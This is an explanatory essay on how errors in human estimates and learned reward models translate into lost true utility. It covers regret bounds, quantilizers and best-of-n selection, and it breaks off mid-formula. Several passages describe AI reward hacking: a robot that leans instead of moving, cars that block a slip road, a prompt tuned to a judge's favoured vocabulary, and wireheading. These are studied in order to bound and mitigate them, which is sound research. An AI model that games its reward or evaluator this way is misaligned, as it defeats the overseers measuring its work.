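# Human estimates as a stand-in for true utility: how large the error can be and how to measure it

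## What does it mean for a human estimate to approximate true utility?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Nobody has written down such a function for anything that matters much. People deciding what to do, and engineers deciding what an AI system should aim at, instead use somebody's judgement of how good an outcome is, or a formula fitted to many such judgements. This does little harm if the estimate is close enough to the true utility. How close it has to be, and how much harm an error does, depend on how we define "close".

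Suppose a buyer who lives abroad has to choose between three newly renovated flats from photographs. *True utility*, written U, is how good each flat really would be for her by her own standards. It covers the daylight and the layout, as well as things the photographs don't show, such as damp behind the new tiles and noise from the neighbours. Her *human estimate*, H, is the value she puts on each flat from what she can see and has time to work out. Suppose she also has a program that learned from her ratings of a few hundred earlier listings. Its score is a *learned proxy*, L, which is a function that a machine has fitted to human estimates or human choices and then optimises. People who train language models call theirs a reward model. A *proxy* is any function that someone optimises in place of U, including H and L.

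Here are invented values, on a scale where 0 is the worst flat she would consider and 100 the best she can imagine:

| Flat | True utility U | Human estimate H | Learned proxy L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 66 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 79 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 30 |

The *error* of a proxy on an outcome is the proxy minus true utility, so a positive error is an overestimate. Flat B looks 15 points better in the photographs than it is, and flat A looks 10 points worse. *Regret* is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. She buys B, and her regret is 20 points.

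A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "buy the flat with the highest score". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a policy as a function from states to actions, and its regret as the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the one the agent follows. This is the same subtraction applied to a whole course of action.

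### Judgement error and learning error

The learned proxy can go wrong because the buyer misjudged the flats, or because the machine mislearned the buyer. The total splits exactly:

L − U = (H − U) + (L − H)

The *judgement error* is H − U, and the *learning error* is L − H. For flat B they are +15 and +4, so the program's estimate is 19 too high. For flat C they are +5 and −5, so the program's estimate is correct only because the errors cancel.

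More ratings and a better learning algorithm can reduce the learning error but not the judgement error, which is already in the ratings. A program that reproduced the buyer's ratings perfectly would still recommend flat B.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a much harsher version of this point. The argument is that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the best predictor of their ratings is one that has learned the mistakes too, and a system that maximised those ratings perfectly would kill the people who gave them. A participant in the discussion says they do not understand this and asks for examples. A mild example is a flat buyer who overrates any room photographed through a wide-angle lens. An accurate model of her ratings would overrate those rooms too. To conclude that such mistakes are lethal, the argument needs a further premise about how large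 they become among the options that a powerful search finds.

### Putting truth and estimate on one scale

A gap of 10 points is meaningful only if someone has defined a point. Decision theorists usually derive utilities from preferences, which don't determine a unique set of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far apart the three are, we can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales represent the same preferences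 equally well, as does any rescaling u′ = a·u + b with a greater than zero.

An error of 0.1 on the first of these scales is therefore an error of 0.4 on the second, even though the holidays are the same. Shifting a scale also changes the error. Someone who marks every flat exactly 20 points too high has an error of 20 on each one but still buys the right flat. The estimate and the true utility therefore have to be on a common scale before one is subtracted from the other. The simplest way is to pick two reference outcomes, give each the same number on both scales, and express every error as a share of the distance between those two numbers.

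An error figure is close to useless without its range, and it can still mislead if the chosen reference outcomes make that range very wide. If the buyer's scale extends down to a ceiling collapsing on her sleeping family, the whole difference between flats A and C may be less than one point in a hundred. "An error of at most 1% of the range" would then allow every mistake that flat buyers ordinarily worry about.

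Choices among lotteries also don't show how one person's utility scale compares with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers can accept exactly the same lotteries even if one sees the three cities as ranging from living hell to a dream come true and the other sees them as ranging from bad to quite bad. When U is meant to be the good of a group, somebody therefore has to decide separately how one member's points count against another's.

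### Three meanings of "small"

The most demanding meaning is a *uniform bound*, a number ε such that the size of the error, |H − U|, is at most ε for every available option. For the buyer's own estimates of the three flats, the smallest such number is 15. A hidden defect in a single flat can push its error above a bound that holds for all the others.

*Average error* is the mean size of the error over outcomes drawn from a stated distribution. This is usually the *base distribution*, meaning the options as they come before anyone has optimised over them, because people normally check a proxy on ordinary cases. With the three flats equally likely, the buyer's average error is 10. An average can hide rare, large errors. If one listing in a thousand has subsidence that no photograph reveals and that takes 90 points off its value, this adds only 0.09 to her average error. She would not notice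 so small an increase, but the subsidence would matter a great deal if she bought that flat.

The last meaning is agreement on the *ranking*, which is how often H and U put two options in the same order. The buyer orders two of the three pairs correctly, but she gets A and B the wrong way round, and that pair decides the purchase. Comparing rankings doesn't require a common scale, and a person who ranks every option correctly will pick the best one even if their numerical estimates are far off.

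That guarantee no longer holds when the options include gambles. Suppose three outcomes have true utilities of 0, 95 and 100, and someone estimates them at 0, 5 and 100. These estimates rank the outcomes correctly. But if this person has to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and the best, they value the toss at 50 and the sure thing at 5. They therefore take the toss and lose 45 points of true expected utility.

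Conversely, tiny errors can scramble the order of nearly equal options with almost no loss of utility. So none of the three meanings can stand in for the others without further assumptions. Published error figures rarely make the difference obvious. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) is one of the better cases, because it reports two kinds of figure. It studies learning from people whose tastes differ, where the usual way of fitting a utility function to their pairwise choices fails to converge on the population's average utility even with unlimited data. In simulations with artificial personas, a changed fitting rule cut the angular error by nearly 35%, a measure that compares the directions of the estimated and true utilities and ignores their scale. The new rule also cut disagreement with the population's true preferences to 8%, from 12% under standard reinforcement learning from human feedback,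 which trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers. Neither figure measures regret. The remaining 8% might be near-ties, where a wrong choice loses almost nothing, or the few choices on which most of the value depends. The researchers could measure error against true preferences only because they simulated the people and so knew what those preferences were.

### Is there a true utility to miss?

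With real people, someone can object that U is a fiction, and that an error measured against a fiction has no size. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) states this worry most carefully. In its example, an AI system tries to find out what a person wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that the news hardly covers. The pictures look much the same as those from a world without the genocide, so the person ranks the two worlds equally, although they would much prefer the one without it. If some of the pictures do show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world lower, the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

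So far this is another case of judgement error, in a grim setting. It is harder to say what the person is estimating.

People care about the actual state of the world, including parts of it they will never see. They want strangers to be happy, and a trick that only makes strangers look happy does not satisfy that want. True utility U therefore cannot be a function of what a person observes. More observation would not fully determine it either, since a real smile and a forced one can look identical.

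But people do not value the microscopic state of the world either, since they cared about one another long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They value things like trees, houses, other people and somebody's happiness. In statistics these are called *latent variables*, quantities that a person infers from the senses using a model of the world rather than observing directly. The model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. Because ghosts do not exist, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish, or how a helper would measure how far it was from being satisfied.

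The phrase "the true value of U in the actual world" has no settled meaning until someone specifies which things in the world, if any, the variables in the person's head correspond to. The lack of this correspondence is the pointers problem. Wentworth concedes that it undercuts his own diagnosis of the genocide case, because blaming the gap between the person's estimate and the real value assumes that a real value exists.

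This does very little damage if ghosts are a side interest, since there are no ghosts to look after. It does more if a person's ideas of honesty and family duty all rest on keeping dead ancestors content. On learning the truth, they would have to work out what to care about instead, and they might not trust their first answer. Most of what people value, though, does seem to correspond to something real. Wentworth himself observes that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that an alien with a quite different picture of the world could still discover that you can learn about other trees by looking at one.

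Some mathematical work addresses how to translate values from one model of the world to another. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) starts with a utility function U defined on an old model and looks for a map φ from each state of a new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state is then the old utility of its translation, U∘φ. The structure of the two models determines φ, which should make their predictions about sensory data as similar as possible. But a best fit exists even when every fit is poor, so the method assigns a utility even to concepts, such as ghosts, that have no good counterpart in the new model. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions with different internal concepts. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variables are functions of the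 other's, and the guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. This result doesn't settle whether another person's happiness meets those conditions, which is the important question here.

### Values that behaviour does not settle

Even if the correspondence holds, we still have to find out what U is, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that observing people's behavior is not enough. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns R into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the policy. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the same policy.

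Preferring simple explanations does not reveal what the buyer wants either, at least when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation in any reasonable programming language. She might want exactly the things she does and pursue them directly, want the exact opposite and always act against her wishes, or want nothing and just behave this way. All three explanations are about as short as a description of her behaviour. The one people would believe, that she wants a dry flat and is easily fooled by photographs, is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that this ambiguity can do harm. Whatever an observer does on her behalf, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes the regret at least half of the worst possible. To infer what she wants, the observer must make *normative assumptions* about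 what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

Irrationality is not even necessary for the problem. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) recalls an older result of Jeffrey and Bolker, that one can shift weight between an agent's probabilities and its utilities without altering any choice the agent makes. If the buyer ignores flood risk, she may think floods unlikely, or she may care little about what happens to her in a flood. Her choices fit both. (The holiday lottery avoids this only because the traveller accepts the stated chances.)

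These results concern what an observer can learn from behaviour. They do not prove that there is nothing to learn, and other evidence, such as what people say or how they think a decision through, might narrow the possibilities. Armstrong goes further. He holds that human preferences are underdefined and partly contradictory, so a person's utility function has to be constructed, partly through arbitrary choices, with no original to check it against. If a function for what someone prefers is mixed with one for how much pleasure they feel, he thinks different weights between 5% and 95% would give very different but acceptable futures, while the extremes risk disaster. One objection is that nobody knows how much value is lost within that range. If the correct weight on preferences were 100%, and a weight of 5% delivered half the value, the loss would equal that from a 50% chance of human extinction.

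*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some values may be incommensurable, in which case no single number represents them. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. A reasonable person may have no answer, and then their preferences do not form a complete ranking.

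### How much uniqueness the argument needs

A partial reply is that many conclusions about bad proxies require much weaker assumptions than a unique U. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth studies proxies that leave out some features of the world that matter, and identifies what each of his conclusions assumes about true utility.

| Conclusion about optimising the proxy | What true utility has to provide |
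|---|---|
| It misses the best attainable state | A best state; no ranking of the rest |
| It ends in a state worse than the starting point | A ranking, which may have gaps |
| True utility can fall below any level one names, if the neglected features can sink far enough | Numbers, up to rescaling and shift |
| It costs a particular amount of utility | Numbers, up to rescaling and shift |

The second row is the useful one. Its condition, which Neth calls Actual Balance, is that some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state in which that feature hits its minimum is worse than today. To accept this about flats, the buyer need only agree that any flat on offer with the worst possible damp would be worse than where she lives now. She doesn't need to decide how much extra damp she would accept for more daylight. Someone who finds literacy and longevity incomparable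 can still make many judgements of this kind.

The reply is partial because it addresses the numbers but not the pointers. Neth assumes that the features are real features of the world and that some states really are better than others. The reply does not answer anyone who denies even that the world without the genocide is better, though few people deny this.

Some claims are about amounts, such as how much regret a uniform bound permits, how large the average error is, or by how many points the highest-scoring option disappoints. These need the full numerical scale. Claims about direction need only a ranking, even an incomplete one. Examples are that pushing a proxy too far leaves people worse off than when they started, or that a rater preferred the worse of two answers. Learning error does not involve U, since it compares a machine's output with judgements that people actually made. Checking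 an estimate against a *reference judgement*, a more expensive and more trusted assessment such as a surveyor's visit, does not involve U either. An estimate based on photographs can differ from the surveyor's assessment whether or not either matches a true utility.

When several utility functions are equally good candidates for the buyer's true utility, a numerical conclusion can still stand if it holds for all of them, but this limits its precision. Suppose two such functions both assign 80 to flat A, but one assigns 55 to flat B and the other assigns 65. The buyer's estimate of 75 for flat B was then too high by either 20 or 10, and no survey can determine which. Under both functions, she should have bought flat A.

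## If the error is small everywhere, how much can be lost?

The buyer's estimates of the three flats were never wrong by more than 15 points, yet she lost 20. She lost more than her largest error because she both underrated the flat she should have bought and overrated the one she did buy. If the error is at most ε in size for every available option, picking the option with the highest proxy value loses at most 2ε of true utility.

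The proof takes three steps. P is the proxy, *a* is the option with the highest true utility, and *b* is the option with the highest proxy value.

- P(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the proxy underestimates *a* by at most ε.
- P(b) ≥ P(a), because *b* has the highest proxy value of all.
- U(b) ≥ P(b) − ε, because the proxy overestimates *b* by at most ε.

Together these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε, so the regret U(a) − U(b) is at most 2ε, or 30 points for the buyer.

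No bound smaller than 2ε works in general. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8, but a person estimates both at 9. Here ε is 1, and a person who breaks the tie in favour of B loses 2. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If B is worth 8.01 and the estimate is 9.01, the person prefers B and loses 1.99.

The proof uses the error at only two options. Writing e for the error P − U, we can calculate the regret exactly:

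U(a) − U(b) = e(b) − e(a) − [P(b) − P(a)]

For the buyer, the regret is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20. The bracket is never negative, so the regret is at most e(b) − e(a). Any error common to all options cancels in this difference, so we can shift a proxy before calculating ε. If the buyer takes 2.5 points off all her estimates, she still buys the same flat, but her largest error falls from 15 to 12.5 and the bound on her regret falls from 30 to 25.

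By the same reasoning, an option that beats every other by more than 2ε on the proxy is also the best by true utility. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what their actions will lead to. The agent departs from its reference behaviour only when the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error in that comparison. On three tool-use benchmarks with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the agent succeeded on an average of 63% of tasks without a world model, 51% when it always followed the world model, and 92% with the rule. The errors here are in predicting consequences rather than valuing them, but both kinds distort the expected total in the same way. The bound is calibrated on earlier comparisons, so it holds with high probability, not certainty.

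### Overestimates do more harm than underestimates

A single ε treats errors in both directions alike, which is wasteful. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that separates them:

regret ≤ min over x of [U(a) − P(x)] + max over x of [P(x) − U(x)]

The minimum is the gap between the best true utility and the highest proxy value, which belongs to the chosen option *b*. The regret equals this gap plus the overestimate of *b*, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate anywhere. For the buyer, the gap is 80 − 75 = 5 and the largest overestimate is 15, so the bound is 20, exactly what she lost.

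The gap stays small as long as there is one good option that she does not underrate much, but the largest overestimate stays small only if she does not greatly overrate any option. Suppose she looks at 100 flats, the best of which is worth 80. She underrates 99 of them by 50 points each but correctly values the remaining one at 78. Her average error is 49.5 points, and she can lose at most 2. Now suppose she values 99 flats correctly but estimates the last one at 85 when it is worth 20. Her average error is only 0.65 points, but she loses 60.

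Current work on AI systems often builds this asymmetry into its definitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a situation and action for which the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true one. This definition is slightly too broad, because an overestimate does no harm as long as a better option still scores higher. The buyer could have overrated flat C, truly worth 30, by 40 points without changing her purchase. The paper then measures misalignment by the average absolute gap between the two rewards over the situations the agent visits, which ignores the asymmetry.

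Buckman and colleagues were studying how to learn a policy from a fixed set of records, with no chance to try anything out. The obvious method is to take the records at face value and choose the policy with the highest estimated return. To guarantee a good result, this method needs enough data to pin down the value of every policy, including all the bad ones, since any of them might look good by accident. Their alternative is pessimism. Suppose we know that the estimate for option x is wrong by at most μ(x). If we subtract μ(x) from each estimate, no option remains overestimated, and the bound becomes

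regret ≤ min over x of [U(a) − U(x) + 2μ(x)]

It is then enough to have one good option whose value we know accurately. Records of a competent person at work might supply one.

The subtraction has to be larger where the uncertainty is larger, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate changes no decision. So the method depends on knowing where the estimates are unreliable. For simple environments with a countable list of situations, Buckman and colleagues derive suitable values of μ from the amount of data on each situation. They wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute an uncertainty with the required guarantee for neural networks.

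### The same bound for policies

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It might suggest that optimising even a slightly wrong reward function leads to disaster. Eric Langlois (2018), in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, shows that it need not. He compares the policy that someone chose using a proxy reward with the best policy, and proves that the regret is at most 3ε under these conditions:

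1. The proxy does not underestimate the return of the best policy by more than ε.
2. Measured by the proxy, the chosen policy is at most ε worse than the best policy.
3. The proxy does not overestimate the return of the chosen policy by more than ε.

If the chosen policy maximises the proxy exactly, it scores at least as high on the proxy as the best policy does, and the bound is again 2ε. Unlike in the case of the flats, the errors here are averages over the situations each policy encounters, so the proxy can be badly wrong about a situation that neither policy reaches without affecting the bound.

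The comparison policy can be a human's own behaviour instead of the best policy, and the result then limits how much worse than the human the agent can be. Langlois uses this to sketch a learning procedure. It fits a reward function that does not underestimate the reward of the steps a human took, lowers the reward wherever the resulting agent goes instead, and repeats. He calls the proposal very flawed and offers it only as an illustration. The procedure requires somebody to know the true reward of every step the human took, and overestimates are hard to prevent because optimisation sends the agent wherever the proxy reward is high.

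In his other example, an agent can move to any point on a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. One proxy puts the reward of 1 at the point 0.999 instead. It looks nearly right when plotted, but the agent goes to 0.999 and gets a true reward of 0. Another proxy assigns 0.999 to the point 1, 0.001 to the point 0.999, and −10 to the point 2. The agent goes to 1 and gets the full true reward.

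The harmless proxy has the larger maximum error, 10 compared with 1 for the harmful proxy. A uniform bound would guarantee only that its loss is at most 20, on a problem where the most anyone can lose is 1. The one-sided bound is 0.002, because the error of 10 is an underestimate of a place not worth visiting. For the harmful proxy, the one-sided bound is 1, which is what the agent loses. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* concludes that an agent loses little by misjudging how much the right things are worth, but can lose a great deal by placing high value on the wrong things.

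### Errors that recur at every step

An agent that acts for a long time can pay for the same small error again and again. Suppose the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility that is t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the error per step is at most ε, the error in the total value of any policy is at most ε/(1 − γ). Applying the 2ε argument to these totals gives

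regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. That is 200 times the error per step, but only 2% of the highest possible total of 100, the same share as for a single step. The guarantee is useless, though, if rewards are so rare that even the best policy earns a total of only 2.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove this bound and show that an agent can lose that much. Their example is the tie between A and B, repeated forever. One action is worth 1 and the other 1 − 2ε, but the agent values both at 1 − ε and takes the worse one every time. Random errors don't cancel out over time either. In another example, each value is too high or too low by ε at random, subject to a maximum of 1. A quarter of the time, the better action gets a low value and the worse one a high value, so the two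 tie and the agent may choose wrongly. If it does, the expected loss is ε/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case.

They mainly asked what happens if such an agent can rewrite itself. They prove that it loses no more than an agent that cannot, provided it optimises perfectly and its utility function does not reward or punish the rewriting as such. An agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to turn itself into one with very wrong values, because that change would be a loss judged by its current values.

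An agent with exactly the right values that optimises imperfectly has no such protection. Suppose its plan at the start is within ε of the best possible. Discounting makes losses in the distant future count for very little at the start, so the plan can still include a successor that eventually wastes everything. The possible loss, measured from step t onwards, grows as ε/γ^(t−1) until it reaches the maximum, which takes a little over 900 steps with the same numbers as before. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that agents will behave this way, but it means that the reassuring result about small errors in values depends on perfect optimisation.

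It also relies on accurate forecasts, and a person who judges a plan has to forecast its consequences as well as value them. Zhu and colleagues bound the effect of both kinds of error over a fixed number of steps without discounting. For a plan of 100 steps, each worth at most 1 point, errors of 0.01 in valuing each step can shift the plan's estimated value by at most 1 point. Errors of 0.01 in the probabilities of what happens next can shift it by up to 49.5 points, because an early forecasting error affects everything after it. The bound for valuation errors grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the bound for forecasting errors grows roughly with its square.

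### Approximation or generalisation?

If small errors everywhere cause only a small loss, then a large loss requires a large error somewhere. If maximising a proxy loses 60 points, the proxy must be wrong by at least 30 about some option. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, John Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation, because the harmful proxies are those that work in familiar circumstances and fail completely outside them. For example, the number of dead snakes handed in for a bounty is a fair measure of pest control until people start farming snakes. Wentworth therefore finds the word "bias" misleading for human ratings, since it suggests the data are roughly right, and he thinks they are wildly wrong in many circumstances.

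Eli Tyre, the other participant in that discussion, is not convinced at first. At 20 he decided to maximise the pages he read per day, and drifted towards light, quick books. He would not describe this as a metric failing to generalise to the unusual domain of easy books.

Tyre has a point. The theorem shows that his metric must have been badly wrong about some books, but not that those books were unfamiliar, and easy books are among the most familiar. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise treats a shift away from familiar cases as only one source of error when an automatic scorer rates a language model's output. His framework replaces the single ε with a limit that grows with the distance between the optimised system and the original, but he adds that a scorer can already be badly wrong close to the start. In one of his cases, automatically revising a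 system's prompt raised the rate at which a judge passed its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Large errors often do occur on unfamiliar cases, but that is an empirical claim and does not follow from the theorem.

A more serious difficulty is that a uniform bound may never be available. Abram Demski, commenting on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, considers such bounds very unrealistic in many cases. He expects enormous errors in a few places, such as wireheading, where an agent tampers with the source of its own reward and makes the proxy completely wrong. He suggests it is more realistic to assume a low average error over the plans that people might think of, but a maximiser may well choose a plan where the error is large. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*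 (2025) proves that a low average error can coexist with large regret.

Demski's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it makes the theorem much less reassuring in practice. ε depends on both the proxy and the set of options, and adding options can raise ε but never lower it. The buyer's ε of 15 holds for three flats. If an agent finds her a fourth that she estimates at 90 but is worth nothing, ε becomes 90 and she loses 80. The more outcomes an AI system can reach or invent, the more chances there are for its proxy to be badly wrong. Another commenter on Langlois's post adds that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary. The 2ε bound does hold against an adversary if ε covers every option, but a capable adversary will look for an option it doesn't cover.

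Thomas Kwa replied to Wentworth that the proxy doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. If extreme true utility is sufficiently more common than extreme error, selecting very hard for a high proxy value can still produce very high true utility, even with no limit on the error. His argument treats the proxy as true utility plus an error term. Another participant objected that in the classic failures, the proxy and true utility may be basically unrelated outside familiar cases. Kwa conceded that independence between utility and error is a very strong assumption, but he still thought the sum was a natural way to describe the problem.

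The one-sided bound supports Kwa's conclusion without any assumption about how common extreme values are. Wentworth allows for larger errors where both the proxy and the true utility are very low. More exactly, an error doesn't affect the choice, whatever its size, if the option still scores below some good one. Accuracy matters at the top of the proxy's ranking, and we can find out which options are there only by searching.

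This suggests checking the highest-rated option before choosing it. If a surveyor visits flat B and correctly values it at 60, the buyer's highest remaining estimate is 70, for flat A, and the surveyor can go there next. If the buyer continues until the leading flat keeps its lead after an accurate inspection, overestimates can no longer cause a loss, and she can lose at most the amount by which she underestimated the best flat. This takes two visits with three flats, but in a search over millions of candidates, she may run out of money for surveyors long before all the overrated ones have been inspected.

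## What if the error is small only on average?

Suppose an agent chooses among a million plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Its estimates are exact for every plan except one, which it estimates at +100 but is worth −100. The true values of the other plans range evenly from 0 to 90. The average error is 200 points divided by a million, or 0.0002. If the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, it always gets −100 when it could have had 90.

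A maximiser picks the plan with the highest estimate, however rare that plan is. With a billion plans instead of a million, the average error would fall to 0.0000002 and the regret would still be 190. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret for a maximiser unless we also know that no plan is very rare. If every plan has a base probability of at least m, no single error can exceed the average error divided by m. That limit holds here, but at 0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 200 it is too large to be useful.

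Testing the estimates is unlikely to reveal the problem. A random sample of 10,000 plans has a 99% chance of missing the bad one, in which case the test finds no error. It takes about three million random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad plan. A machine that learns from sampled ratings has the same difficulty, because its training error is also an average over the plans in the sample. This is how a learned proxy can have a low training error and still cause high regret, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves can happen.

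### Choosing less hard

In the discussion of *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Demski suggests that agents called quantilizers do better than maximisers when only the average error is small. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans by their estimates, takes the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether the agent causes a crash.

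Let D(x) be the base probability of plan x, S(x) the probability that the agent selects it, and e(x) the error of its estimate. A quantilizer never selects a plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution produces it, so

Σ S(x)·|e(x)| ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(x)·|e(x)| = average error / q

With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest estimates. The bad plan is one of them, so the expected error is 200/10,000 = 0.02, exactly the limit. The agent's expected true utility is 89.5, compared with 45 for a random plan.

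The 2ε argument for uniform bounds also applies here. Among all selection rules that give each plan at most 1/q times its base probability, the quantilizer has the highest expected estimate. Each of these rules has an expected error of at most the average error divided by q. The quantilizer's expected true utility therefore falls short of the best rule's by at most twice that limit, or 0.04 points here.

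*Best-of-n* selection draws n plans at random from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest estimate. Engineers often use it to pick among a language model's answers. A plan can win only if it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability, so the expected error is at most n times the average error. For the million plans, the figures are:

| Plans sampled | Limit on expected error | Expected error | Expected true utility |
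|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 89.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 89.7 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 88.1 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 19 | 71.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 126 | −30.1 |

Sampling more plans helps until n is about 700 and does harm after that. An agent that sees only its estimates cannot detect this, because the expected estimate of the winning plan keeps rising with n throughout the table.

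### When errors cancel in the average

These limits use the average size of the errors. An average in which overestimates and underestimates cancel is much less useful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into an explicit reward that the agent knows and an implicit reward that it doesn't. The implicit reward averages at least −k over the base distribution, which is a set of human demonstrations.

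If the explicit reward never underestimates performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at most k/q below its explicit reward. If it can underestimate by up to c, the possible shortfall rises to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01 and c = 50, the second term alone is 4,950 points. The top 1% of plans could each be 4,950 points worse than they look without changing the average error, if the other 99% were each 50 points better than they look. Underestimates, which did little harm under the one-sided bound, can therefore offset large overestimates when only the net average is checked. With no limit on underestimates, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

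Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with human demonstrations and misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving game and in video pinball. The guarantee applied only in pinball, and even there not strictly, because the agents had only a sample of demonstrations to learn from and could only approximate the top fraction.

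### Squared errors and the chi-squared divergence

Reward models are often judged by their mean squared error, and there is a matching limit for it. It measures how far the agent's choices are from the base distribution by the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(S‖D) = Σ D(x)·[S(x)/D(x) − 1]² = Σ S(x)²/D(x) − 1

This is zero if the agent chooses exactly as the base distribution does, and it grows quickly if the agent favours rare plans. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that Σ a·b is at most √(Σ a²) × √(Σ b²). Taking a = S(x)/√D(x) and b = √D(x)·|e(x)| gives

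Σ S(x)·|e(x)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(Σ D(x)·e(x)²)

The last factor is the root-mean-square error under the base distribution. The agent must never select a plan whose base probability is zero, because the divergence would then be infinite.

In the example, the root-mean-square error is √(40,000/1,000,000) = 0.2. For the maximiser, 1 + χ² is a million and the limit is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, which equals its actual error. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, 1 + χ² is 100 and the limit is 10 × 0.2 = 2, a hundred times its actual expected error. The squared version is loose here because squaring gives heavy weight to the one huge mistake. It is closer to the true error when the errors are even. If every estimate were wrong by one point, the quantilizer's expected error would be 1, the limit from the squared error would be 10, and the limit from the average error would be 100. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is at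 most n, so the expected error is at most √n times the root-mean-square error.

People who train language models usually limit optimisation with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[S(x)/D(x)] over the agent's choices. Moving from the 1% quantilizer to the maximiser raises the KL divergence from 4.6 to 13.8, but the chi-squared divergence from 99 to 999,999. A KL penalty therefore discourages very rare plans much less than a chi-squared penalty does, which matters most when errors are heavy-tailed.

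### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Measuring an average error requires both functions to be on the same scale. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead use correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over the situations and actions that a base policy produces, is r > 0. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

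In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars stuck behind them never get on.

The definition excludes functions that nobody would have thought reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But it doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, so a high correlation doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the example of the million plans, the correlation is about 0.99997, and maximising the proxy still lowers the result from an average of 45 to −100.

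Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that avoids situations and actions the base policy never produces. Let G(U) be the policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and G(P) its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

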